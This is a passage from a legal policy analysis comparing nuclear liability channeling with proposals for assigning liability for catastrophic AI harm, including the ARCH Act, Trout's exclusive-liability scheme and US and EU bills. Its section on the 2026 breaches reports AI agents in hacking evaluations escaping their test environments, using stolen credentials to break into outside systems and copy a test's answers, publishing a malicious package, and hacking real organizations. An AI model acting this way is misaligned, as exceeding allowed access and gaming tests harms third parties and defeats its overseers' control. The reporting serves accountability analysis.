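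*Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that foreign reactor makers held back because they regarded the risk as commercially unviable. The Obama administration tried to solve the problem in 2015 with an insurance pool, but companies objected to its cost and to the remaining liability.

Uncertainty about the maximum loss may have deterred suppliers more than the recourse clause did. An operator could not use recourse to recover more than it had paid, which was ₹15 billion at most, and a company that sells reactors for billions of dollars could survive that. Yet Norton Rose Fulbright calls the suppliers' exposure open-ended. Section 46 of the Act, which preserved claims under other laws, may partly explain the difference. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* describes it as allowing tort claims against operators, but suppliers feared that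 courts would apply it to them as well.

The SHANTI Act replaced the 2010 law in December 2025. Under Section 16, an operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly says so or if someone caused the accident intentionally, according to Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act*. This is essentially the treaty rule. The operator's liability cap for the largest plants doubles to ₹30 billion, and the government is responsible for losses above the cap up to a total of 300 million Special Drawing Rights, according to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025).

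It is tempting to conclude that supplier liability kept foreign reactors out of India and that its removal will bring them in. But several other things kept them out too:

- Land: local opposition and slow land purchases held up the sites that India had set aside for foreign reactors.
- Price: India and the French supplier argued for years over what electricity from a proposed plant at Jaitapur would cost.
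- Financing: Westinghouse, one of the American candidates, filed for bankruptcy in 2017.
- Ownership: only state-controlled companies could run a nuclear plant, so a foreign supplier had a single customer.

The 2010 law did not deter every supplier. Russia's state nuclear company started building more reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, in 2017. Because it is state-owned, it may worry less about liability than a private supplier would, or it may have negotiated a price that covered the risk.

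The new Act will not settle the matter either. It opened the industry to private companies and protected suppliers at the same time, so either change could explain any new orders. It is also less than a year old, and reactor contracts take much longer to negotiate. India's experience supports the claim that liability can deter suppliers, but the claim has less force for AI because chip makers and cloud providers already sell to model developers on a huge scale without immunity.

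### The effect on safety

No study isolates the effect of supplier immunity on nuclear safety. There have been too few accidents for a statistical comparison, and countries with different liability rules also have different regulators and reactor designs. Comparing the United States with the treaty countries is of limited use because the operator's cover protects American suppliers, so they too have little to lose from the public's claims.

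*Shared Liability* (Rathore, 2026) argues that India's 2010 recourse clause gave suppliers a critical incentive to improve safety because they knew a defect could cost them money. This is plausible, but no accident tested the clause, and most of the foreign suppliers it might have influenced never built anything in India.

Fukushima shows that exclusive and unlimited liability may not make an operator careful. The commission that Japan's parliament appointed found "a multitude of errors and willful negligence" by TEPCO, its regulators and the government. TEPCO had overlooked new research on tsunamis, and its preparations for a severe accident fell short of international standards. Nobody knows whether it would have been even more careless if its liability had been capped. But a company with ¥120 billion of cover and a legal promise of state help does not face the full cost of a ¥13.76 trillion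 accident, even if its liability is legally unlimited.

There is even less evidence about the suppliers. The claimants in Tokyo argued that immunity had created a serious moral hazard among reactor makers, but the High Court treated this as a policy question for the legislature and did not decide whether it was true. The American courts dismissed the suits against GE before trial, so the allegations about the cliff and the basement generators remain unproven.

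## Which proposals would channel AI liability, and how far do they go?

Proposals to put AI liability on one party differ on which party that should be and whether victims could still sue the others. Trout would make the frontier developer the only party that victims can sue, as nuclear law does with the operator. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that makes developers strictly liable but leaves victims free to sue everyone else under existing law. A study for the European Parliament also recommends a single liable party, but that party would usually be the business that uses the AI system, not the company that trained the model.

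### Trout's exclusive liability

Trout's 2024 proposal applies to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. Only the developer of the frontier model would be liable for the harm to outsiders. Its liability would be strict, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. The developer would lose most of the usual defenses, but it could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage afterward.

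Trout chooses the developer because economists generally favor putting liability on the "least-cost avoider," the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Trout cites Buiten, de Streel and Peitz on AI liability, and Price and Cohen on medical AI, as finding that developers tend to be that party. Deployers can also prevent harm, but they can do less as a model becomes more autonomous and as the developer's knowledge of it outstrips theirs. Trout expects both conditions to hold for models that could cause a catastrophe.

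This is a good reason to make the developer liable, but a weaker one to give everyone else immunity. The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost overall can't necessarily take every precaution at the lowest cost. In the blackout, the contractor could have required a person's approval before the agent opened a circuit breaker, which would have cost far less than retraining the model. The research that Trout cites compares developers with the businesses and people who use AI, so it doesn't support exempting a cloud provider or a chip maker.

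Trout supports exclusivity itself because it would mean fewer lawsuits and a smaller total exposure for insurers, reasons much like those in the Paris Convention's commentary. In 2025, Trout, who hopes that insurers will act as private regulators, added that exclusivity would let them inspect a developer's laboratory without risking a lawsuit. Courts can hold insurers liable when they take on a serious role in a client's safety, which may discourage them from inspecting or advising a developer. But a statute could protect insurers alone and leave cloud providers and deployers open to claims.

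Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay, and argues that raising it much past $200 billion would lead developers to do less business without making them more careful. A $200 billion cap would make no difference in the $100 billion blackout, because the developer runs out of money at $60 billion. The compulsory insurance might not add much either. In 2025 Trout suggested policies of about $2 billion or more, and a $2 billion policy would cover 2 percent of the blackout's damage. Victims would depend on the developer's own assets for nearly all the rest.

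A companion paper by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government cover losses that private insurers cannot. The state would indemnify developers and charge them fees, ideally in proportion to the risk each one creates. A matching scheme would then return the money to the industry as funding for research to reduce those risks. The Tokyo High Court relied on a similar indemnity when it upheld immunity for reactor makers. A legislature that adopted exclusivity without the indemnity would copy the Japanese arrangement's protection for suppliers but leave out the indemnity that helped justify it.

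By 2025, exclusivity had become less central to Trout's proposal. Trout still thought it went well with compulsory insurance, but mainly recommended requiring a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophic risks. The proposal included exclusive liability and a cap as two ways to reduce premiums. The case for exclusivity is now easier to test because it depends mostly on how much it would lower those premiums.

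### The ARCH Act clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. Section 5 would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, like the use of dynamite. A frontier developer would then be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused. Section 4 would rule out the defense that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

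Section 3 defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. A hundred deaths in unrelated accidents could therefore meet the test, which makes the Act broader than its name suggests. If the hundredth death came in October, the family of someone who died in January might not know until then whether it had a claim under the Act.

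The same section limits who counts as a frontier developer. The company must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The company must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model, meaning one that can work across at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause catastrophic harm. The draft puts the 10²⁶ threshold in brackets, like the name of the state, so that each legislature can choose its own.

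The threshold applies to the company, so the company can meet it even if its large training run did not produce the model that did the damage. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, instead describes the threshold as applying to the model. Under that version, a company that had trained one enormous model would not be strictly liable for its smaller ones.

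Section 5 makes all frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes those that trained, fine-tuned or released the model or an earlier model it came from. If one frontier developer trained the blackout model and another retrained it, victims could collect from either, and the two would then split the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. A court would have to estimate how much of the model's dangerous ability came from the original training and how much from the later work, and no established method exists for measuring this.

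Section 6 exempts deployers, companies that build the model into their products, distributors, providers of cloud and other infrastructure, end users, suppliers of data and software tools, and accredited universities from liability. It does not list chip makers, but they are not liable either, because only a frontier developer can be liable under the Act. Infrastructure providers and suppliers of data and tools lose this exemption if they direct or materially shape the model's development.

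The exemption is much weaker than a nuclear supplier's immunity. Section 6(c) preserves exempt parties' liability "under any other provision of law," and Section 8 preserves victims' existing claims, including negligence and product liability. The Act is therefore a case of one-way channeling. In the blackout, victims could sue the developer without proving negligence and could still sue the contractor and the cloud provider for negligence. If they proved it, they could collect the $40 billion that legal channeling would leave unpaid.

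Section 7 voids any contract requiring anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The Future of Life Institute explains that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto small firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. The ban makes sense for a startup that must accept the developer's standard terms or go without the model, but it also protects giant cloud companies, which is harder to justify.

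Read literally, the ARCH Act's ban would also void developers' liability insurance, because a liability policy is a contract in which someone other than a developer promises to indemnify and defend the developer. The institute can hardly have intended this, and a court might refuse to read the clause that way, but a legislature should add an exception for insurers. The question matters because the Act does not require developers to carry insurance. The Act also does not cap what they owe victims. It caps only the civil penalties that a state attorney general can seek, at $5 million per violation, and that cap does not apply to harm to critical infrastructure.

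### How the two compare with the Vienna Convention

| | Vienna Convention (1963 text) | Trout (2024) | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The nuclear operator, without proof of carelessness | The frontier developer, without proof of carelessness | Every frontier developer in the chain of development, without proof of carelessness |
| Who is immune | Everyone else | Everyone else | Nobody; others are exempt only from the Act itself |
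| Recourse | Only under a written contract or against an intentional wrongdoer | Not specified | Against other frontier developers; indemnities from anyone else are void |
| Cap | Countries may set one, but not below $5 million | Yes, possibly around $200 billion | None |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not required |
| Court | Courts of one country, normally where the accident happened | Not specified | Any court with jurisdiction |

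Trout's proposal matches the nuclear model on liability, immunity, cap and insurance, but leaves out recourse and jurisdiction. Without limits on recourse, developers could seek reimbursement from cloud providers, which would bring back the duplicate insurance that exclusivity is meant to avoid.

The ARCH Act and the Vienna Convention take nearly opposite approaches to recourse, since the Act voids the kind of indemnity contract on which the convention relies. It is less clear whether a developer that had paid the blackout's victims could recover from a careless contractor under ordinary contribution law. The Act provides for contribution only among frontier developers, but it does not expressly bar claims against others. If courts allowed such claims, deployers would face the liability that the ban on indemnities was meant to spare them, though only when they had been careless.

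The Act avoids an old objection to channeling, that it prevents victims from holding negligent parties to account. Germany and Austria contested channeling partly on these grounds while governments were drafting the Paris Convention, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026). Trout's proposal is open to the same objection.

The ARCH Act's reliance on state adoption is another weakness. A state's version would apply whenever a resident suffered the harm or someone in the state could use the model, so a developer might face different versions for the same disaster. Congress could also prevent states from adopting the Act. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

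### A European proposal that chooses the user

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini 2025), a study requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for the AI systems that EU law treats as high-risk. Victims would claim from a single "operator," the business that controls the system and profits from using it, which would normally be the last business in the chain before the victim. The operator's liability would be uncapped, and it could escape liability only in cases of force majeure (an overwhelming outside event) or perhaps if the victim had been totally reckless.

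The study revises a regulation that the Parliament proposed in 2020. That draft allowed an AI system to have several operators and made them jointly and severally liable, with compulsory insurance. It also capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or economic loss, with each cap shared among all victims of the same operation of the system. If the blackout had killed 100 people, their families would have received at most €20,000 each.

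Bertolini objects to having several operators because sometimes nobody can work out what went wrong. If a driver with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm dies in a crash, the cause may be the driver's mistake, a nerve signal the arm misread, or a technician's bad servicing. Joint and several liability does not help the family if each defendant can plausibly say that its part of the system worked. A law could make every operator liable regardless, but then all of them would insure against the same accidents, raising the total cost of insurance. Nuclear insurers raised much the same objection to covering suppliers.

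A single operator would avoid this by paying victims first and settling responsibility afterwards. Bertolini would give it an express right of recourse against the other companies in the chain, and it could combine many small losses from one defect into a single claim. India's 2010 nuclear law had the same basic design, making one party liable to victims and exposing suppliers to recourse. But India's operator was a state-owned power company, while Bertolini's is often a modest business.

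This is a serious problem for catastrophes. In the blackout, the operator would probably be the utility, which runs the grid and deals with the public. Victims would claim from the utility, and if it went bankrupt, the scheme would give them no direct claim against the developer, which had $60 billion. Tran warns that small and medium-sized AI companies may be unable to absorb the risk that nuclear operators can, and thinks choosing a single party is close to infeasible in such a fragmented industry. The warning applies mainly to channeling liability to deployers, because frontier developers are few and large. This is one of the better reasons for choosing developers.

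Bertolini's second version uses the definitions in the EU's AI Act and would hold liable both the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. This would help the blackout's victims because it could make a company further up the chain liable, but there would no longer be a single defendant. The study was meant to influence the proposed AI Liability Directive. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, so neither version currently has a bill to amend.

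Other proposals take only part of the nuclear model, or none of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends layered coverage for AI catastrophes, in which private insurers and the industry pay first and the government covers the rest. This could work whether victims can sue one company or several. A bill in Congress would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

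### What counts as a catastrophe

The nuclear treaties cover damage from nuclear incidents of any size, so they do not have to define a catastrophe. An AI law limited to catastrophes must define one, because the same model can cause harms as minor as a bad email or as serious as a power grid shutdown. Trout suggests possible criteria including a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) and the people or facilities affected. The ARCH Act sets numbers for deaths, injuries and property damage, but not for infrastructure. A federal bill proposed by the AI company Anthropic would set different thresholds and let the government block models that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That bill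 concerns the release of models, not compensation, but a court would have the same difficulty applying its numbers.

Mistakes about the threshold matter more under exclusive liability. Suppose an AI agent destroys property, and experts disagree over whether the loss was $950 million or $1.05 billion. Under the ARCH Act, the answer determines whether victims can use strict liability against the developer, but they keep their negligence claims either way. Under a version of Trout's proposal with a $1 billion threshold, it also determines whether the contractor and cloud provider are immune. Those companies would spend heavily to prove that the event was a catastrophe, while the developer would usually argue that it wasn't. Victims wouldn't know whom to sue until the dispute was settled.

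Trout's Critical AI Occurrences include events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, which adds to the difficulty. An agent that opened one circuit breaker and caused $5 million of damage might have come close to shutting down the whole grid. If that is a Critical AI Occurrence, a careless contractor escapes liability for a fairly ordinary accident that it could have paid for. The American nuclear system avoids some of this problem by having the NRC decide whether an accident is extraordinary. An AI statute could have an agency make the same kind of decision by a deadline. The agency would still need clear criteria, which are hardest to write for near misses.

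### Who is the developer?

Under both the Paris Convention and the IAEA's consolidated text of the Vienna Convention, the government designates the operator of a nuclear installation before any accident. Neither Trout nor the ARCH Act provides for anyone to designate a model's developer in advance. A reactor also stays in one place, and strangers cannot easily copy or alter it. A model is a set of numbers, called weights, that other people can copy, retrain and combine with other software.

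**Fine-tuned models.** Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Suppose a startup fine-tunes the blackout model on manuals from power companies and accidentally weakens its safeguards. The startup has never done a training run near 10²⁶ operations, so the ARCH Act exempts it and makes the original developer strictly liable, though the startup can still be sued for negligence. Under exclusive liability, a court would have to pick one of them. If it picked the original developer, the startup would owe nothing for its mistake. If it picked the startup, victims might have a claim only against a company with $5 million.

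The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to the ARCH Act, has a test for who is liable when someone modifies a model. Someone who makes a "substantial alteration" replaces the developer as manufacturer for the harm that the alteration causes. The developer must prove that the change materially altered the model's abilities, behavior or risks in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning does not count. The test is sensible in that bill, which also holds distributors and deployers liable. In an exclusive system, all compensation would depend on the test, and victims would again face the kind of dispute over responsibility that exclusivity is meant to prevent.

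Distillation trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one, usually at much lower cost. The ARCH Act includes the developer of the imitated model in the chain of development, even if it did not agree to the copying. Suppose a rival collects millions of answers through false accounts and uses them to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, 1 percent of the threshold. If the rival has never done a larger run, it is not a frontier developer, because the Act requires both a large run and control of a frontier model. Victims could then bring a strict liability claim only against the company whose model was imitated, and a court might find that company's role too remote. The companion bill requires only one of those two conditions, so it would make the rival strictly liable if the copy was itself a frontier model.

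**Open weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. Section 5(d) of the ARCH Act makes these developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, for five years after release. If a company published its weights in January 2027, the clause would cover a catastrophic blackout caused by the model in December 2031 but not one in February 2032. The company might dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, which would bring back some of the argument that strict liability is supposed to remove.

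It is also unclear whether the five-year period is a real limit. The general rule in Section 5(b) covers "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model, and the chain of development includes developers that released weights. A victim in 2032 could therefore argue that the general rule still applied. The Future of Life Institute's summary treats five years as the limit, and courts often let a specific clause override a general one, but clearer wording in the Act could easily settle the matter. The draft also refers here to a "high-capability AI model," a term it never properly defines.

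Nuclear law has no good equivalent for open weights. When an operator ships fuel, an identifiable recipient can always take over liability. A developer that publishes weights makes them available to everyone, and most recipients could not pay for a disaster. Leaving liability with the developer is the only way to ensure that a solvent company is liable. But the developer would then pay for harm from uses it could neither see nor stop, and an insurer would find that risk very hard to price.

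**Stolen weights.** Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear operator pays for damage from fuel stolen from it, however good its security was. The ARCH Act has no such rule. A developer whose weights were stolen is probably still in the chain of development because it trained the model, even though it did not release the weights. But it could argue that the thief was the legal cause of the harm, and judges might disagree about this. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill would have courts consider how well the developer protected its weights when they decide whether the model was defective. Applying the nuclear rule to AI would be simpler, and it would give developers a strong reason to guard their weights, since they would pay for any catastrophe that followed a theft.

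**Several models acting together.** Suppose an agent running on one company's model misreads the grid's state, and an agent running on another company's model acts on the error and opens the breakers. Both models caused the resulting blackout, since it would not have happened without both. But neither model is derived from the other, so the two developers are not in the same chain of development, and the ARCH Act's rules on joint liability and contribution may not apply to them. If they don't, ordinary state law would apply. The Paris Convention expressly lets victims collect from either nuclear operator, up to that operator's limit.

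The Act's 12-month count of deaths leaves another gap. If two developers' models each caused 60 deaths in separate accidents over a year, there would be 120 deaths but no claim, because the threshold of 100 applies to each developer's models separately. Strict liability also does not solve the problem Bertolini describes, because victims still have to prove whose model caused the harm, even if the records cannot show which agent opened the breakers. A legislature could presume that every frontier model involved was a cause and let the developers divide the liability among themselves, but then two companies and two insurers would be covering the same blackout.

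Google trains frontier models, rents out cloud computing and designs its own AI chips. If carelessness in its cloud business contributed to a catastrophe caused by its own model, immunity for that business would not protect Google, because it would still be liable as the developer. An independent cloud provider that made the same mistake would be immune, so under exclusive liability the consequences of the mistake would depend on who owned the servers.

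It would also give a large company a reason to split itself up. The company could put its model business into a subsidiary with $5 billion and keep its cloud and chip businesses, worth far more, in separate companies that counted as suppliers. Section 6(b) of the ARCH Act tries to prevent this by denying the exemption to a developer's parent, subsidiaries and affiliates, but only when whoever controls these companies also manages the daily work on the models. A parent that owned all the shares but left daily decisions to the subsidiary's managers might qualify for the exemption. Victims could still sue the parent or the cloud business for negligence under the ARCH Act, but under exclusive liability they could collect only from the subsidiary. An exclusive-liability statute would therefore need a test based on ownership as well as management.

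## Would a single defendant make victims' claims simpler?

Today, victims of an AI disaster can sue any company if they can show that its carelessness helped cause the disaster. Making the developer solely liable would spare them from identifying which companies were at fault, but it would also stop them from collecting money from any other company.

### Who victims can sue today

Most of these claims would be for negligence. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a model writes a computer worm during testing, the worm escapes and damages machines around the world, and the developer may be liable for failing to contain it. They also warned that judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they think "enormous" damages are unfair. A judge might well find it unfair to hold a cloud provider liable for $100 billion because it closed one security ticket.

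Product liability can be easier for victims because in many states they can win by showing a product was defective, even if its maker was careful. But van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually do not treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one, and that the legal standard varies considerably between states. A victim in one state might therefore have a claim that a victim in another lacks.

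Contracts then move the loss from one company to another. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, Anthropic's consumer terms make users fully responsible for what its model Claude does on their behalf. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Warranty Disclaimer* gives a similar reading of the terms for businesses that build on Claude. Cohere, another developer, has a clause that limits either side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the blackout's contractor had paid $2 million in fees under such a clause and then paid victims $1 billion. It could recover at most $2 million from the developer, however careless the developer had been. Like an indemnity, the clause would not bind the victims.

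In the European Union, victims will soon be able to sue more companies. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Without having to prove carelessness, an injured person can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component (which could be an AI model), or a company that substantially modified the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. Each liable company owes the whole amount, and no contract can exclude the claim. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

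This is another way to spare victims the search for the right defendant, because someone who can collect everything from any of four companies does not need to know which one was most at fault. But the directive would cover only part of the harm from the blackout. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost personal data and damage to property that they do not use purely for work. A factory could not claim for a week's lost production.

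### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers while their developers were testing them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while the company was measuring their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models reached the internet by finding and using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, another vendor's software that OpenAI used to supply them with program packages. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to get into Hugging Face's production database and copy the answers to the test.

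Several parties besides OpenAI had some part in the Hugging Face breach. Artifactory and Hugging Face both had security flaws, and people had left their account passwords publicly visible. But the case against OpenAI looks by far the strongest. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so victims didn't need a channeling rule to identify the defendant.

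Fault is harder to divide in the breaches that Anthropic found when it checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Claude broke into three real organizations, in some cases through weak passwords. In one test it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, when it did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic traces the breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment, and acknowledges that either company could have caught the open connection.

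Under ordinary law, a victim could sue both Anthropic and Irregular, and each could blame the other or the victim's weak password. Under exclusive liability, only Anthropic would be liable. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone," but that commitment to fix its testing does not settle who compensates the victims.

No court has had to divide these losses. Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September, but it wants an order keeping the company's agents out of other people's systems rather than damages, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

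California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The state wants court orders, the return of money lost through the alleged practices, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would together owe about $400,000. A court might count far more violations, but penalties do not go to victims.

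The complaint also names 100 unknown defendants, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Plaintiffs in California commonly do this so they can add parties they identify later. The state's lawyers did not want to rule out other defendants, even though the main one was obvious.

The political argument is about the harder case, in which one company builds the model and another uses it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But there are few precedents on who pays, because a model's behavior depends on both its developer and the person instructing it. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs,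 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Bessent has also told lawmakers that he opposes the "liability exemption" that he said AI labs were asking for, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

### American bills that spread liability

The main American bills would let victims sue more than one company. The most detailed is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would let victims sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and would make the developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident. Harm would include financial injury, so people who lost only income in the blackout might be able to claim.

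A deployer would be liable under the Act if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, section 302 would have the court dismiss the deployer from the case, but only if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would be liable to the same extent as the developer and could then try to recover the money from it. Section 201 would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might include a cap like Cohere's.

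The Act would come close to giving victims a single defendant in an ordinary case, with a second as a backup, but it has gaps. A contractor that carelessly let an agent open circuit breakers might have neither modified the model nor misused it on purpose. Victims would then have to sue it under state negligence law, which the Act would leave in place unless the two conflicted. The Act also lists individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as those who can sue, so a company such as Hugging Face might not be able to. Where developer and deployer are both at fault, section 302(c) makes each "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm it caused itself. Despite the wording, that reads like several liability, and the difference could determine whether victims recover their whole loss.

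The AI Agent Accountability Act, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents, came out of a hearing on September 30, 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

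*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill that would make a company operating an agent liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Existing law often requires a person to have acted "knowingly" or "intentionally," and a former Justice Department official told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company that made it. The bill would solve much of this problem for claims against developers but less of it for claims against operators, because victims would still have to prove what the operator knew.

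Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft released on October 7, would help third parties sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as concerned with claims for damages, the kind the blackout's victims would bring.

None of the three has become law, and any bill Congress does not pass before the session ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The subject will probably return, since EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing AI bills that include company liability. Hawley's position is unusual in his party, though, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that it also puts him at odds with the White House.

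### What victims would still have to prove

The table compares the work that victims face in an ordinary lawsuit with what remains if the developer is both strictly and exclusively liable.

| Task | Does it remain? |
|---|---|
| Finding out which companies were careless | No |
| Waiting while defendants sue one another over their shares | No |
| Answering a defendant that blames a company outside the case | No |
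| Proving that an AI model caused the harm | Yes |
| Proving whose model it was | Yes |
| Proving the size of each loss | Yes |

The first three tasks can take years. In the blackout, the contractor would point to the developer's test results, the developer to the missing human approval, and both to the cloud provider's closed ticket. Each would hire experts. Most strong claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and a victims' lawyer can settle more easily with one company than with three that each want the others to pay first.

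Strict liability alone would let victims sue the developer and ignore everyone else. Exclusivity would also prevent the developer from bringing the others into the case or reducing its share of the liability by blaming them.

However, defendants who blame each other can help victims by producing evidence. A developer may disclose little on its own. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted documents. In an ordinary lawsuit, a cloud provider accused of carelessness would want to produce its own logs to show that the model had gone wrong. An immune cloud provider could still be a witness, but it would gain nothing by helping.

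The 2026 breaches show how hard it can be to work out whose model was behind an attack. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, announced that an AI agent had broken in, and only afterwards learned that the models were OpenAI's. Two of the organizations that Claude hacked had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI did not disclose two earlier breaches, of a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems, until outside researchers found them.

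OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them. State laws in California, New York and Illinois generally require developers to report incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, along with some cases of deception by a model. Making only the developer liable does not help a victim who cannot find out which developer it was.

The cancer claims after Three Mile Island failed because the plaintiffs couldn't prove causation, but the blackout's victims would find it easier to prove. Everyone would know that the power had failed, and the logs might show which agent opened the breakers. The value of the victims' losses, such as what a closed restaurant would have earned in ten days, would be harder to prove. Standard formulas like TEPCO's would help, and they work just as well with several defendants.

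### How much of the loss victims recover

Suppose the developer in the $100 billion blackout has $20 billion instead of $60 billion, and the cloud provider can still pay any amount. The contractor still has $1 billion, and the jury's split is still 50% to the contractor, 40% to the developer and 10% to the cloud provider.

| Rule | Developer pays | Cloud provider pays | Contractor pays | Victims recover |
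|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal channeling | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | 20% |
| Several liability | $20 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 31% |
| Joint and several liability | $20 billion | $79 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

Under joint and several liability, victims recover in full only if they can prove that the cloud provider was careless. If they have a one-in-four chance of proving it, and the contractor's $1 billion is left out, they can expect to recover the developer's 20 percent plus a quarter of the remaining 80 percent, or 40 percent. That is twice the 20 percent they get under legal channeling.

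Delay does not eliminate the gap either. At 5 percent interest, $100 billion paid in ten years is worth about $61 billion today, and victims would do better taking $20 billion at once only if the wait were at least 33 years. A family that has lost its home may not be able to wait even two years, which is a good argument for making the developer pay quickly, but not for taking away the family's claim against the cloud provider.

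If the developer can pay the whole loss, victims lose nothing under legal channeling and avoid a dispute among defendants over who is liable. The case for a single defendant is therefore much stronger if developers can pay for nearly any disaster their models could cause.

### What a trillion-dollar developer could pay

The strongest reply to the calculation above is probably that some developers could raise the money. In late 2026, investors value several companies that train frontier models at more than $1 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could raise $100 billion, a tenth of its value, by selling new shares or borrowing against its future profits, and victims might then be paid in full without a claim against anyone else.

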